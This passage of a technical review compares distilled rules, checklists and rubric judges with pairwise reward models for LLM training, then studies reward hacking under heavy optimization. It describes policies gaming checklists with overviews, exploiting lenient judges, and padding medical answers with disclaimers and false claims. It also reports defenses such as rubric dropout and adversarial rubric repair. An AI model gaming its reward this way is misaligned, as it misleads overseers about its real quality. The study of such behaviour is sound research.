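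The 7.5 has no effect on training, because GRPO scores each response relative to the others for the same prompt and a constant cancels. The factor of 10 matters only because it can affect which response ranks higher. Wang and Xiong sampled two responses per prompt, and GRPO divides the gap between their rewards by the standard deviation of those rewards, which is proportional to the gap. The higher-scoring response therefore gets the same credit whether it wins by 0.1 or by 5, and the rules change training only on prompts where they reverse the ranking that the rest of the reward would give. If there were 25 rules, for example, satisfying one more would add 0.4 points, which could reverse the ranking only if the two responses were otherwise within 0.4 points of each other.

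The table compares the resulting policy with others trained with the same reward model but without rules. "Length control" is GRPO tuned to limit length, and "length penalty" subtracts half a point for every 300 tokens beyond the first 300. The UltraFeedback win rates are against the starting model, and the AlpacaEval win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
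|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 10.8% | 7.2% | 6.40 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 15.2% | 11.1% | 7.09 |
| GRPO | 75.9% | 15.1% | 16.1% | 7.68 |
| GRPO, length control | 75.9% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 7.40 |
| GRPO, length penalty | 76.1% | 16.2% | 12.5% | 7.29 |
| GRPO with rules | 77.2% | 21.6% | 18.6% | 7.85 |

Training with the rules beat the best baseline by only about a point on UltraFeedback, the dataset the rules came from. On AlpacaEval, whose prompts come from elsewhere, it beat the best baseline by almost five points and the same GRPO setup without rules by 6.5. A second set of rules, taken from R1's final explanations instead of its reasoning, gave 19.7%, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular set.

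Wang and Xiong trained a separate policy for MT-Bench, using rules from expert judgments on 40 of its 80 two-turn questions, and tested it on the other 40. It scored higher than plain GRPO on the second turn (7.83 against 7.38) and slightly lower on the first (7.88 against 7.98).

Wang and Xiong also ran the four GRPO setups for two passes over the data to see whether longer training would hurt performance. On UltraFeedback, all four performed similarly at first. After step 52, plain GRPO and the version with a length penalty got worse, while the length-control version and the policy with rules held steady. On AlpacaEval, the policy with rules finished about five points ahead of the baselines.

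These tests used only 128 prompts. With a win rate near 20%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the size of the lead at any one checkpoint is uncertain. Rules also weren't necessary to prevent the decline on UltraFeedback, since the length-control baseline avoided it too. Compared with plain GRPO, that baseline used a KL penalty five times as heavy and a lower learning rate. The policy with rules avoided the decline with plain GRPO's settings, which counts in the rules' favor.

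These results are good evidence for adding rules to a pairwise reward model. They don't show that rules could replace the reward model, because every reinforcement-learning run also used it.

### How much an instruction to be concise contributed

Wang and Xiong supplemented the distilled rules with an instruction that did not come from the comparisons. They told the judge to mark a rule as satisfied only if the response was also concise. A response the judge considers long-winded can therefore fail every rule and lose up to 10 points.

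They trained two more policies to see what this instruction and the factor of 10 contributed. A policy missing both scored 14.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, and a policy missing just one of them scored 16.5%. Both did worse than the length-control baseline (16.8%), which used no rules. The paper's text describes the 16.5% policy as lacking the factor of 10, but its results table lists it as lacking the conciseness instruction.

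The policy with the 16.5% length-adjusted win rate probably lacked only the conciseness instruction. Before the adjustment it won 21.6% of comparisons, compared with 16.1% for plain GRPO, and a rule score with a tenth of the weight would be unlikely to produce that large a gain. Its win rate fell after the adjustment, which also suggests that it wrote long answers, as a policy without that instruction might.

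If that reading is right, rules without the instruction gave 16.5%, a length penalty without rules gave 16.2%, and rules with the instruction gave 21.6%. Neither the rules nor the length penalty helped much alone. But a penalty that counts tokens is cruder than a judge that can distinguish padding from detail, and Wang and Xiong didn't test a judge that looked only for conciseness, so it's hard to say how much of the five-point gain came from the preferences that the rules captured.

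### Checklists in place of a reward model

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* did test replacement, but with checklists that came from the instructions rather than from comparisons. The policies in the table below started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each reward determined the winner in each pair of sampled responses, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs.

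In the table, IFEval is the share of prompts on which the policy passes every programmatic check under strict scoring. InFoBench is the share of listed requirements the policy meets, and FollowBench is how often it meets all of a prompt's constraints. The last two columns are win rates, the first adjusted for style and the second for length.

| Reward that picked the pairs | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
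|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5% | 78.1% | 71.4% | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| Skywork (27B) | 68.0% | 82.0% | 69.5% | 50.3% | 41.5% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 70.2% | 83.5% | 70.4% | 46.4% | 38.1% |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 68.9% | 76.1% | 70.3% | 44.4% | 33.4% |
| 72B judge with checklists | 72.6% | 84.1% | 75.3% | 48.4% | 37.1% |

The checklists were the only reward that never made the policy worse. They raised its IFEval score by just 0.1 points under strict scoring and 2.3 points under looser scoring (75.0% to 77.3%), and the researchers warn that slight differences on this test are probably noise. Skywork lowered the policy's score by 4.5 points on strict IFEval and 1.9 on FollowBench, but it beat the checklists by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval and 1.9 on Arena-Hard.

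The checklists did best on the three tests that score a response by whether it meets stated requirements, which is also how the checklist reward works. Skywork did best on the two tests scored by which response is better overall, the same judgment annotators make in a comparison. Developers could reasonably prefer the checklists if they care about exact instructions, or Skywork if they care about general conversation.

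The judge without a checklist is a more controlled comparison than the reward models because it uses the same 72-billion-parameter model as the checklist judge, with a nearly identical prompt, and also averages 25 scores. Training on its scores made the policy worse than the starting model on four of the five tests. Adding checklists improved the results on all five, by 3.7 to 8.0 points. Some of this gain came from small programs that checked requirements such as whether a given word appears. Without those programs, the checklist policy scored 73.8% on FollowBench, still 3.5 points above the policy trained on the judge's scores alone.

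A checklist can help a judge tell good responses from bad ones. In one example, the task was to translate a greeting into Spanish. One response was correct, and another was a jumble of several languages. Without a checklist, the judge gave both 100 points. With a checklist that included whether the text was an accurate and complete translation, it gave the correct response 95.2 and the jumble 0.

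In another example, the user wanted a sentence containing the word "dense". The checklist judge scored two good sentences 97.3 and 96.6, while Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0. The researchers consider reward models too sensitive to wording, but the gap between Skywork's scores may also reflect a real preference for one of the sentences. A reward that distinguishes between two acceptable answers can still improve a policy that already meets the basic requirements, which may explain why Skywork did so well on AlpacaEval.

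The quality of the checklists also matters. When the language model wrote them from the instruction alone, without sample responses, the policy's FollowBench score fell from 75.3% to 72.8%, and its strict IFEval score fell to 69.5%, below the starting model's. For Qwen2.5-7B, the version of the model without instruction training, training with checklists raised the FollowBench score from 38.8% to 51.7%, but training on WildChat responses to imitate them raised it more, to 55.8%.

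In early experiments, policies learned to game the checklists, sometimes by writing an overview of the response instead of the response itself. The researchers fixed this by adding the same hand-written requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight. Under this requirement, a response must address the request directly, without unnecessary or off-topic material, and in a tone that suits the context. Wang and Xiong's conciseness instruction has a similar purpose. In both cases, people had to add a general requirement that the automatically written rules lacked or didn't enforce strongly enough.

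### A larger run with adaptive rubrics

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, training a policy with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active at a time. They replaced the scalar reward model, which outputs a single score, with a system called OpenRS. It starts from a meta-rubric, a written guide to choosing and weighting criteria. Experts wrote the first version. A language model then proposed additions, deletions and changes, and a search kept the versions that best helped a judge match the human labels on about 2,000 comparisons.

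This distillation is unusual because the model that proposed the edits received only each version's accuracy, not the comparisons themselves. The preferences were therefore used to select the general rules, not to generate them. This selection still raised the judge's score on RewardBench 2, from 85.4% with the experts' version to 90.7% with the refined one.

During training, the judge compares each response with a reference response, picked at random from the policy's own answers to the same prompt. It first lists how the two differ, then writes weighted criteria for those differences and gives each criterion a verdict $v_k$ between −2 and 2. A separate calculation combines the verdicts into

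$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

In the antibiotics example, with Response B as the reference, Response A scores $(6-1)/4 = 1.25$ if it gets +2 for accuracy (weight 3) and −1 for warmth (weight 1). The system then adds or subtracts points for requirements a program can check, such as a word limit.

Jia and colleagues kept the starting policy, prompts and training settings the same and changed only the reward. In a third run, the judge followed the same principles but scored each response separately.

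| Test | Scalar reward model | Rubrics, one response at a time | Rubrics, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (many instructions at once) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (grading creative writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

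The average gain of 2.9 points comes mostly from JudgeMark-v2. Without that test, it would be about one point. EQ-Bench fell by a point.

The middle column is the fairest test of written criteria, because a scalar reward model also scores one response at a time. There the rubrics gained only 1.0 point on average, and the policy lost 1.7 points on factual questions. The other 1.9 points came from judging responses side by side. A judge can do that without a rubric, but the experiment didn't test this, so it doesn't show whether the side-by-side version would have done as well without rubrics.

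Jia and colleagues also noticed that the policy trained with rubrics took clearer stances and wrote with more feeling than the one trained with the scalar reward model. They suggest this may be an ability that emerges in training, like the self-correction seen when models train on math problems. A simpler explanation is that the judge scored opinionated answers higher, so the policy learned to produce them.

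### Distilled rubrics for image models

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* trains policies on rules drawn from labeled comparisons, without a learned reward model, but the policies produce images rather than text. Building the rubrics takes as few as 100 preference pairs. About 87% of first-draft rubrics reproduced the preference label they were meant to explain, and the method discarded fewer than 4% after trying to fix the rest. In training, the policy makes two images for each prompt, and a judge using the combined rubric picks the better one. The better image gets a reward of 1 and the other gets −0.1.

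The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, using three different judges, each with and without the rubric. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image contains what the prompt describes, and TIIF measures how well images match their instructions.

| Judge | GenEval, no rubric | GenEval, rubric | TIIF, no rubric | TIIF, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 73.8 | 74.9 |
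| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 74.8 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.80 | 75.7 | 76.9 |

Before training, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.66 and 71.1. The rubric improved the result with every judge on every benchmark in the study, including two for image editing, and it did the same for a second image generator, BAGEL. Such a consistent improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But most of FLUX's improvement came from training on the judge's choices, even without a rubric. With Gemini as the judge, GenEval rose by 0.11 without a rubric and by another 0.03 with one. The rubric mattered more for BAGEL, which gained 0.05 without it and another 0.05 with it.

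The abstract claims that the method outperforms pairwise reward models. The experiments support this only for judging accuracy, since none of the reported policies was trained on such a model. HPSv3, a reward model fitted to human comparisons of images, agreed with people on 76.9% of test pairs from its own dataset but on only 60.2% from another benchmark. Gemini scored 76.6% and 75.1% without a rubric, and 78.3% and 78.9% with one. The rubric therefore added 1.7 and 3.8 points, and most of Gemini's lead over HPSv3 on the second benchmark was present without it.

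Rubrics also did little to stop the judge from favoring an image because of its position. Gemini with a rubric picked the right image 92.2% of the time in the original order and 64.4% in the swapped order, so the swap changed its choice on at least 27.8% of pairs. In training, some of the reward therefore depends on which image comes first. Adding examples of human preferences with reasons to the prompt that generates the rubric reduced the gap between the two orders from 28 points to 9.

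### The missing experiment and shared weaknesses

No published run appears to train one policy on distilled rules alone and another on a pairwise reward model fitted to the same comparisons. Wang and Xiong had most of what they needed for this test, and could have trained on the rules alone by dropping the reward model from their formula. But their rules came from 256 comparisons and their reward model from a set about 130 times as large, so a fair test would also have to equalize the data, preferably at several sizes. Kawabata and Sugawara came close with C2. Policies trained with it beat policies trained with a judge fitted to the same comparisons, but C2 writes a new rubric for every pair, and the judge already reasoned before each verdict.

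The language-model policies are also mostly small. Wang and Xiong trained an 8-billion-parameter model, and the checklist policies have 7 billion parameters and learned from a judge ten times that size. Some of the apparent advantage of written criteria may come from knowledge passing from a large model to a small one. In the OpenRS run, where the judge and the policy were about the same size, rubrics that scored one response at a time gained only one point. But this was a single run with one policy, and the reward model used for comparison may have been weak or strong for its kind.

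Language models did much of the grading. GPT-4o judged the UltraFeedback comparisons and GPT-4 judged MT-Bench, while AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rely on similar judges. If the model that writes the rules and the model that grades the final policy share a bias toward tidy, thorough answers, the policy can score higher without people liking its answers any more than before. Tests scored by programs, such as IFEval, avoid this problem. On IFEval, checklists beat Skywork by 4.6 points and OpenRS beat its scalar counterpart by 0.7, but both rubric systems also used programs to check requirements during training. Their advantage there may come as much from those programs as from a judge reading written criteria.

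Finally, rules take far more compute to apply. A pairwise reward model reads each response once, whereas Wang and Xiong's judge gives a separate verdict for every rule. Grading the responses for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* took 92 hours on eight high-end GPUs, compared with about three hours to train each policy. Cutting the number of scores per checklist item from 25 to 5 reduced this to 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent. Jia and colleagues ran their judge on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of each training step. In the checklist and AutoRule experiments, the researchers didn't use a similar amount of compute on the competing reward model, for example by fitting a larger one or averaging several, either of which might have narrowed the gap.

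## Reward hacking when each kind of reward is optimized hard

Most of the training experiments compared policies only at the end of training. To watch reward hacking develop, researchers train a policy on one reward, the *proxy*, and periodically score its responses with a stronger judge or reward model, the *gold* reference. The reference isn't used in training, so the policy isn't rewarded for exploiting the reference's errors. The policy is probably improving if both scores rise, and has probably reached over-optimization if the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

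A version of the test that needs less compute leaves the policy unchanged. The researchers use *best-of-n sampling*, in which they sample $n$ responses to each prompt and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. A larger $n$ optimizes the proxy score harder.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a proxy score can differ from true quality. A model has three possible responses to a prompt. It gives a good one (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The proxy mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the bad response, so it scores the three at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Best-of-n sampling gives the following averages.

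| Responses sampled | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 256 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The proxy helps at first because it ranks the two common responses correctly. Larger samples are more likely to include the bad response, and the proxy picks it whenever it appears.

Not every flawed proxy produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score still ranks responses correctly, so selecting on it does no harm even though every score is wrong. Harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favor responses that the optimizer can find.

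### Scaling laws for pairwise reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic account in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the gold reference in place of people, had it label comparisons, and fitted smaller reward models to those labels. Then they optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. Let $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$ measure how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

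$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's flaws outweigh the gains. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n sampling and $d = e^{\alpha'/\beta' - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size, and quality peaked higher with larger reward models.

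With invented coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4. Picking the best of $n$ responses gives a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so reaching the peak takes about 148 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can move a policy much further, so over-optimization is mainly a concern with that method.

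*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO degrades in a similar way to the reward models of 2022 once the policy has moved far enough, even though DPO doesn't fit a separate reward model. Retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round of retraining helps less than the one before.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found the same pattern in judges that generate their verdicts as text. In one run, the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge reasoned before answering. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating rose from 1808 to 1972 by this judge but fell from 803 to 502 by the reference. On the usual Elo scale, a 300-point gap means the stronger side wins about 85% of the time. A second policy, trained with an off-the-shelf version of the judge, peaked at a much lower reference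 rating of 542, but it did so at step 460, when the first policy had already fallen to 502. The trained judge was therefore the better reward only if the developer stopped in time. The paper cautions that a falling reference rating doesn't prove a decline by human standards.

### Judges that credit what isn't there

A policy trained on written rules can exploit either the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rules. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) distinguishes between the two. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts in some runs and 19,800 science prompts in others. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of model-written rubrics. Like most rubrics that researchers have tested under heavy optimization, these were not distilled from comparisons.

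For each subject, Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the responses against the same rubrics used in training, so any gap between the training score and the panel's score came from the difference in judges.

To measure how much of the policy's progress was false, they defined an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, they looked at criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. Let $N_{i,k} = 1$ for such a criterion $k$ on prompt $i$, let $J_{i,k} = 1$ if all three panel members reject it, and let $w_{i,k}$ be its weight. Then

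$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}.$$

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The measure probably understates the problem, because a criterion counts as rejected only if every panel member rejects it.

| Run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
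|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of what the policy had just learned was wrong according to the whole panel. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of verdicts, but optimization concentrates on the other 17%. Its errors also mostly favored the policy. On science prompts, it credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 19.8% of its verdicts and did the reverse in 4.4%.

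The rate may have risen because the policy found more of the judge's mistakes, or because it ran out of real improvements, so that mistakes made up more of the new credit. Either way, the policy stopped improving. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The training judge's score kept rising until about the end, so anyone watching only that score would have had no reason to stop training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase in exploitation, about 25 points.

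HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, served as an outside check. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. On these figures, the policy lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper's text gives 25%. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and it found three kinds of failure. For each kind, the table gives one case from the study and an invented version using the antibiotics question.

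| Failure | Share | Case from the study | Antibiotics version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the criterion counts as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion required explanations of at least three items, and the judge accepted several examples without them | The criterion asks what causes colds and what antibiotics act on, and the reply covers only the cause |
| Something unstated counts as stated | 34.6% | The judge accepted a recommendation without the required reason for it | The criterion asks why rest helps, and the reply only recommends rest |
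| A loose match counts as exact | 29.4% | The judge accepted a related concept in place of the required one | The criterion asks for a doctor's visit after ten days, and the reply just mentions doctors |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A better judge leaves the policy fewer mistakes to exploit but doesn't eliminate any one type.

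Calling three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They sampled responses with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then computed the average log-probability per token that the policy assigned to those responses without the rubric ($\ell^{\mathrm{prompt}}$) and with it ($\ell^{\mathrm{cond}}$). The *self-internalization gap* is the average of $\ell^{\mathrm{prompt}} - \ell^{\mathrm{cond}}$. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would with it. In all four runs the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

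In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when the medical rubric was in its prompt. That is about twice the highest score the policy trained with the weak judge reached without seeing the rubric. The policy scored lower because it lacked information about the rubric's criteria, and the judge's mistakes gave it wrong information about them.

### Good scores on an incomplete rubric

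A strong judge can't penalize what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel compared the policy's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubrics and once without them.

On the 432 prompts where both comparisons had a majority winner, the judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy 86% of the time, and the judges without it preferred the original model 82% of the time. (The paper's text gives 85.8% and 78.4%, which don't quite match its table of counts.) The trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of those prompts. The judges without the rubric also rated specific qualities from 1 to 7.

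| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The most likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% was on avoiding errors or respecting limits. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, presumably because disclaimers are easy to add to any medical answer. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

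On prompts where the policy met more "include" criteria, it also made more false claims (correlation 0.20). But the proportion of its claims that were false was essentially uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more errors because it made more claims, and nothing in the reward discouraged it from making them.

The prompt for the judges without rubrics still listed five qualities, including conciseness, and told them to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. Judges with other instructions might have scored the trained policy higher, and no people took part in this comparison. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss than the fall in conciseness, since few users want more errors.

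The pattern also held on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. HealthBench's own rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding problems, which may explain the smaller reversal, but the prompts are also different. Across the main runs, using the strong judge cut the decline in overall quality by more than half in medicine (from 2.26 points to 0.95) and by about four fifths in science (from 1.65 to 0.31).

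### A falling part inside a rising total

A policy can also neglect criteria that are on the list. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts from RubricHub and sorted the criteria into five groups: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, communication style and safety. The total score kept rising while the communication style score stagnated, and within that group the scores on conciseness criteria fell steadily. The policy was meeting other criteria by listing irrelevant or redundant material.

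A weighted sum makes this trade worthwhile, because points for content can compensate for a lost point on brevity. Xia and colleagues therefore make responses compete within each group of criteria. GRPO already scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Their method, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation, does this separately for each group $d$ and then averages over the $D$ groups that the prompt's rubric covers:

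$$R_i = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{r_{i,d} - \mu_d}{\sigma_d},$$

where $r_{i,d}$ is response $i$'s score on group $d$, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score across the sampled responses.

Take three invented responses and ten equally weighted criteria.

| Response | Content (of 9) | Brevity (of 1) | Ordinary total | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
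| A | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.16 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1.03 |

The ordinary total gives the highest reward to A, while the balanced score gives it to B. Dividing by the standard deviation mattered. When Xia and colleagues averaged the raw group scores instead, the policy did worse than one trained on the ordinary total, because groups with widely spread scores dominated the average.

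### Hiding criteria from the policy

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random subset of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. They reasoned that a fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target. If an opening bulleted summary always satisfies "well-organized", the policy gets that credit at every step, on every prompt whose rubric includes the criterion. Dropout makes the credit unreliable. At a given step, the same remaining criteria apply to all responses to a prompt, so their scores stay comparable.

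They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. They tested the models on other datasets, ResearchQA (a set of research questions) and the hard subset of HealthBench. The table gives the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
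|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Without dropout, the science policy lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600. By then, every response ran to the length limit, and late responses were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. Dropout slowed this decline, but the policy with 50% dropout still lost 16.4 points. The medical policy did slightly worse with 60% of the criteria dropped than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the important qualities.

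Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the reference score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points in their main comparison.

Nearly every result comes from a single training run. In the one exception, Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with ordinary dropout and got 26.2% and 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout. Those two runs differ by more than the two-point gain from dropout on the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, so that gain could be due to chance. Dropping similar criteria together gave 25.1% and 25.9% on the 4-billion-parameter policy, which is better or worse than ordinary dropout depending on which runs are compared. The seven-point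 gain in science is more convincing.

Xia and colleagues tested dropout in their own setup, alongside their balancing method. Each figure is an average over steps 400–600.

| Reward | Arena-Hard v2.0 | ResearchQA | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Full rubric | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Rubric with 50% dropout | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
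| Rubric with balanced groups | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Both methods beat the full rubric on every test. Balancing helped least in medicine, where the rubrics were already spread most evenly across the groups. The total rubric score rose as fast with balancing as without it, so balancing didn't work by slowing training.

On ResearchQA, Xia and colleagues' policy trained with the full rubric peaked at 80.0 and stayed near that level, whereas Yang and colleagues' policy fell from a peak of 63.2% to an average of 41.6%. Both groups trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's science rubrics for 600 steps. Xia and colleagues used a newer judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which may be why their policy didn't collapse, though the setups also differed in other ways, including how the groups graded the test.

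### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout and balancing can't add a missing criterion. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method that tries to find missing criteria before training starts. One language model writes a response that should pass every item on the rubric despite a serious defect. If the judge gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric until the response loses points. The cycle repeats up to seven times.

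In one example, a rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer is Paris. A response that says Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repair adds a check on the city's location. The final rubrics are hardly longer than the first drafts. On JudgeBench, the average rose from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

The repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine sets of comparisons, compared with 70.1% for first drafts and 74.0% for the best competing method. Most of the gain over first drafts depended on the attacking model writing out the bad response in full. When it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, and the repaired rubrics did worse than the first drafts on two of the nine sets.

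Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 33.6% with repaired rubrics and 30.2% with first-draft rubrics. But the study didn't track a proxy and a reference during training, so its evidence on reward hacking is indirect. The strongest hint is that, with this policy, the best competing method had slightly higher raw win rates than RubricArmor but lower ones after adjustment for length and style. RubricArmor also depends on its attacker finding the exploits that a policy will later discover. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, by contrast, added its universal requirement after policies gamed the checklists.

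### What carries over to distilled rules

Almost all of this evidence concerns rubrics that language models wrote for individual prompts. The only long run with distilled rules, AutoRule's two-pass experiment, combined those rules with a pairwise reward model.

The judge's mistakes should carry over to distilled rules, because the same kinds of model apply them, though the mix of mistakes may change. ICAI's rules have at most ten words, so few have multiple parts that a judge could check incompletely, but a judge is more likely to accept a loose match to a short, vague rule. ICAI+ adds conditions and exceptions, which give the judge more parts to overlook.

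A constitution could be easier to exploit than a per-prompt rubric. RubricHub's medical rubrics average about 30 criteria, most of them specific to the question. A five-rule constitution applies the same rules to every prompt, so a trick that satisfies one of them earns reward across prompts. Yang and colleagues worry about this with shared templates. Their version of dropout offers less protection when there are only five rules, because it always keeps at least three criteria.

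Distilled rules may balance what to include and what to avoid better than rubrics written from a prompt alone. They draw on rejected responses, which show what annotators disliked and which a model writing from a prompt alone doesn't have, and ICAI prompts specifically for bad traits. But distillation can produce rules that favor length, as it did on AlpacaEval, and a policy trained on them would pad its answers even if the judge applied the rules perfectly.

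### Readable features and fitted scores on the same comparisons

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) came closest to a fair comparison under equal optimization pressure in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. They had a language model score responses on 13 human-readable features, such as factuality, readability and whether the response is too long, then used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit one weight per feature to the comparisons. People chose the features in advance, so only the weights come from the comparisons. The paper tests this method against a standard pairwise reward model. In one version of the test, both started from the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL and used the same comparisons, 20,000 each from HH-RLHF and SHP, a dataset of answers to questions posted online.

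Go and colleagues first fitted each kind of reward twice, on separate halves of the data. They used one copy to pick the best of $n$ responses, with $n$ up to 256, and the other to score the winner. For the standard model, the gap between the two copies' scores widened as $n$ grew, so the chosen responses owed part of their high scores to chance patterns in one copy's training data. The scores from the two feature-based copies stayed much closer, which reflects the lower estimation error that theory predicts for a small class of rewards. But this agreement doesn't show that the scores are right, because both copies use the same 13 features and would miss anything those features leave out.

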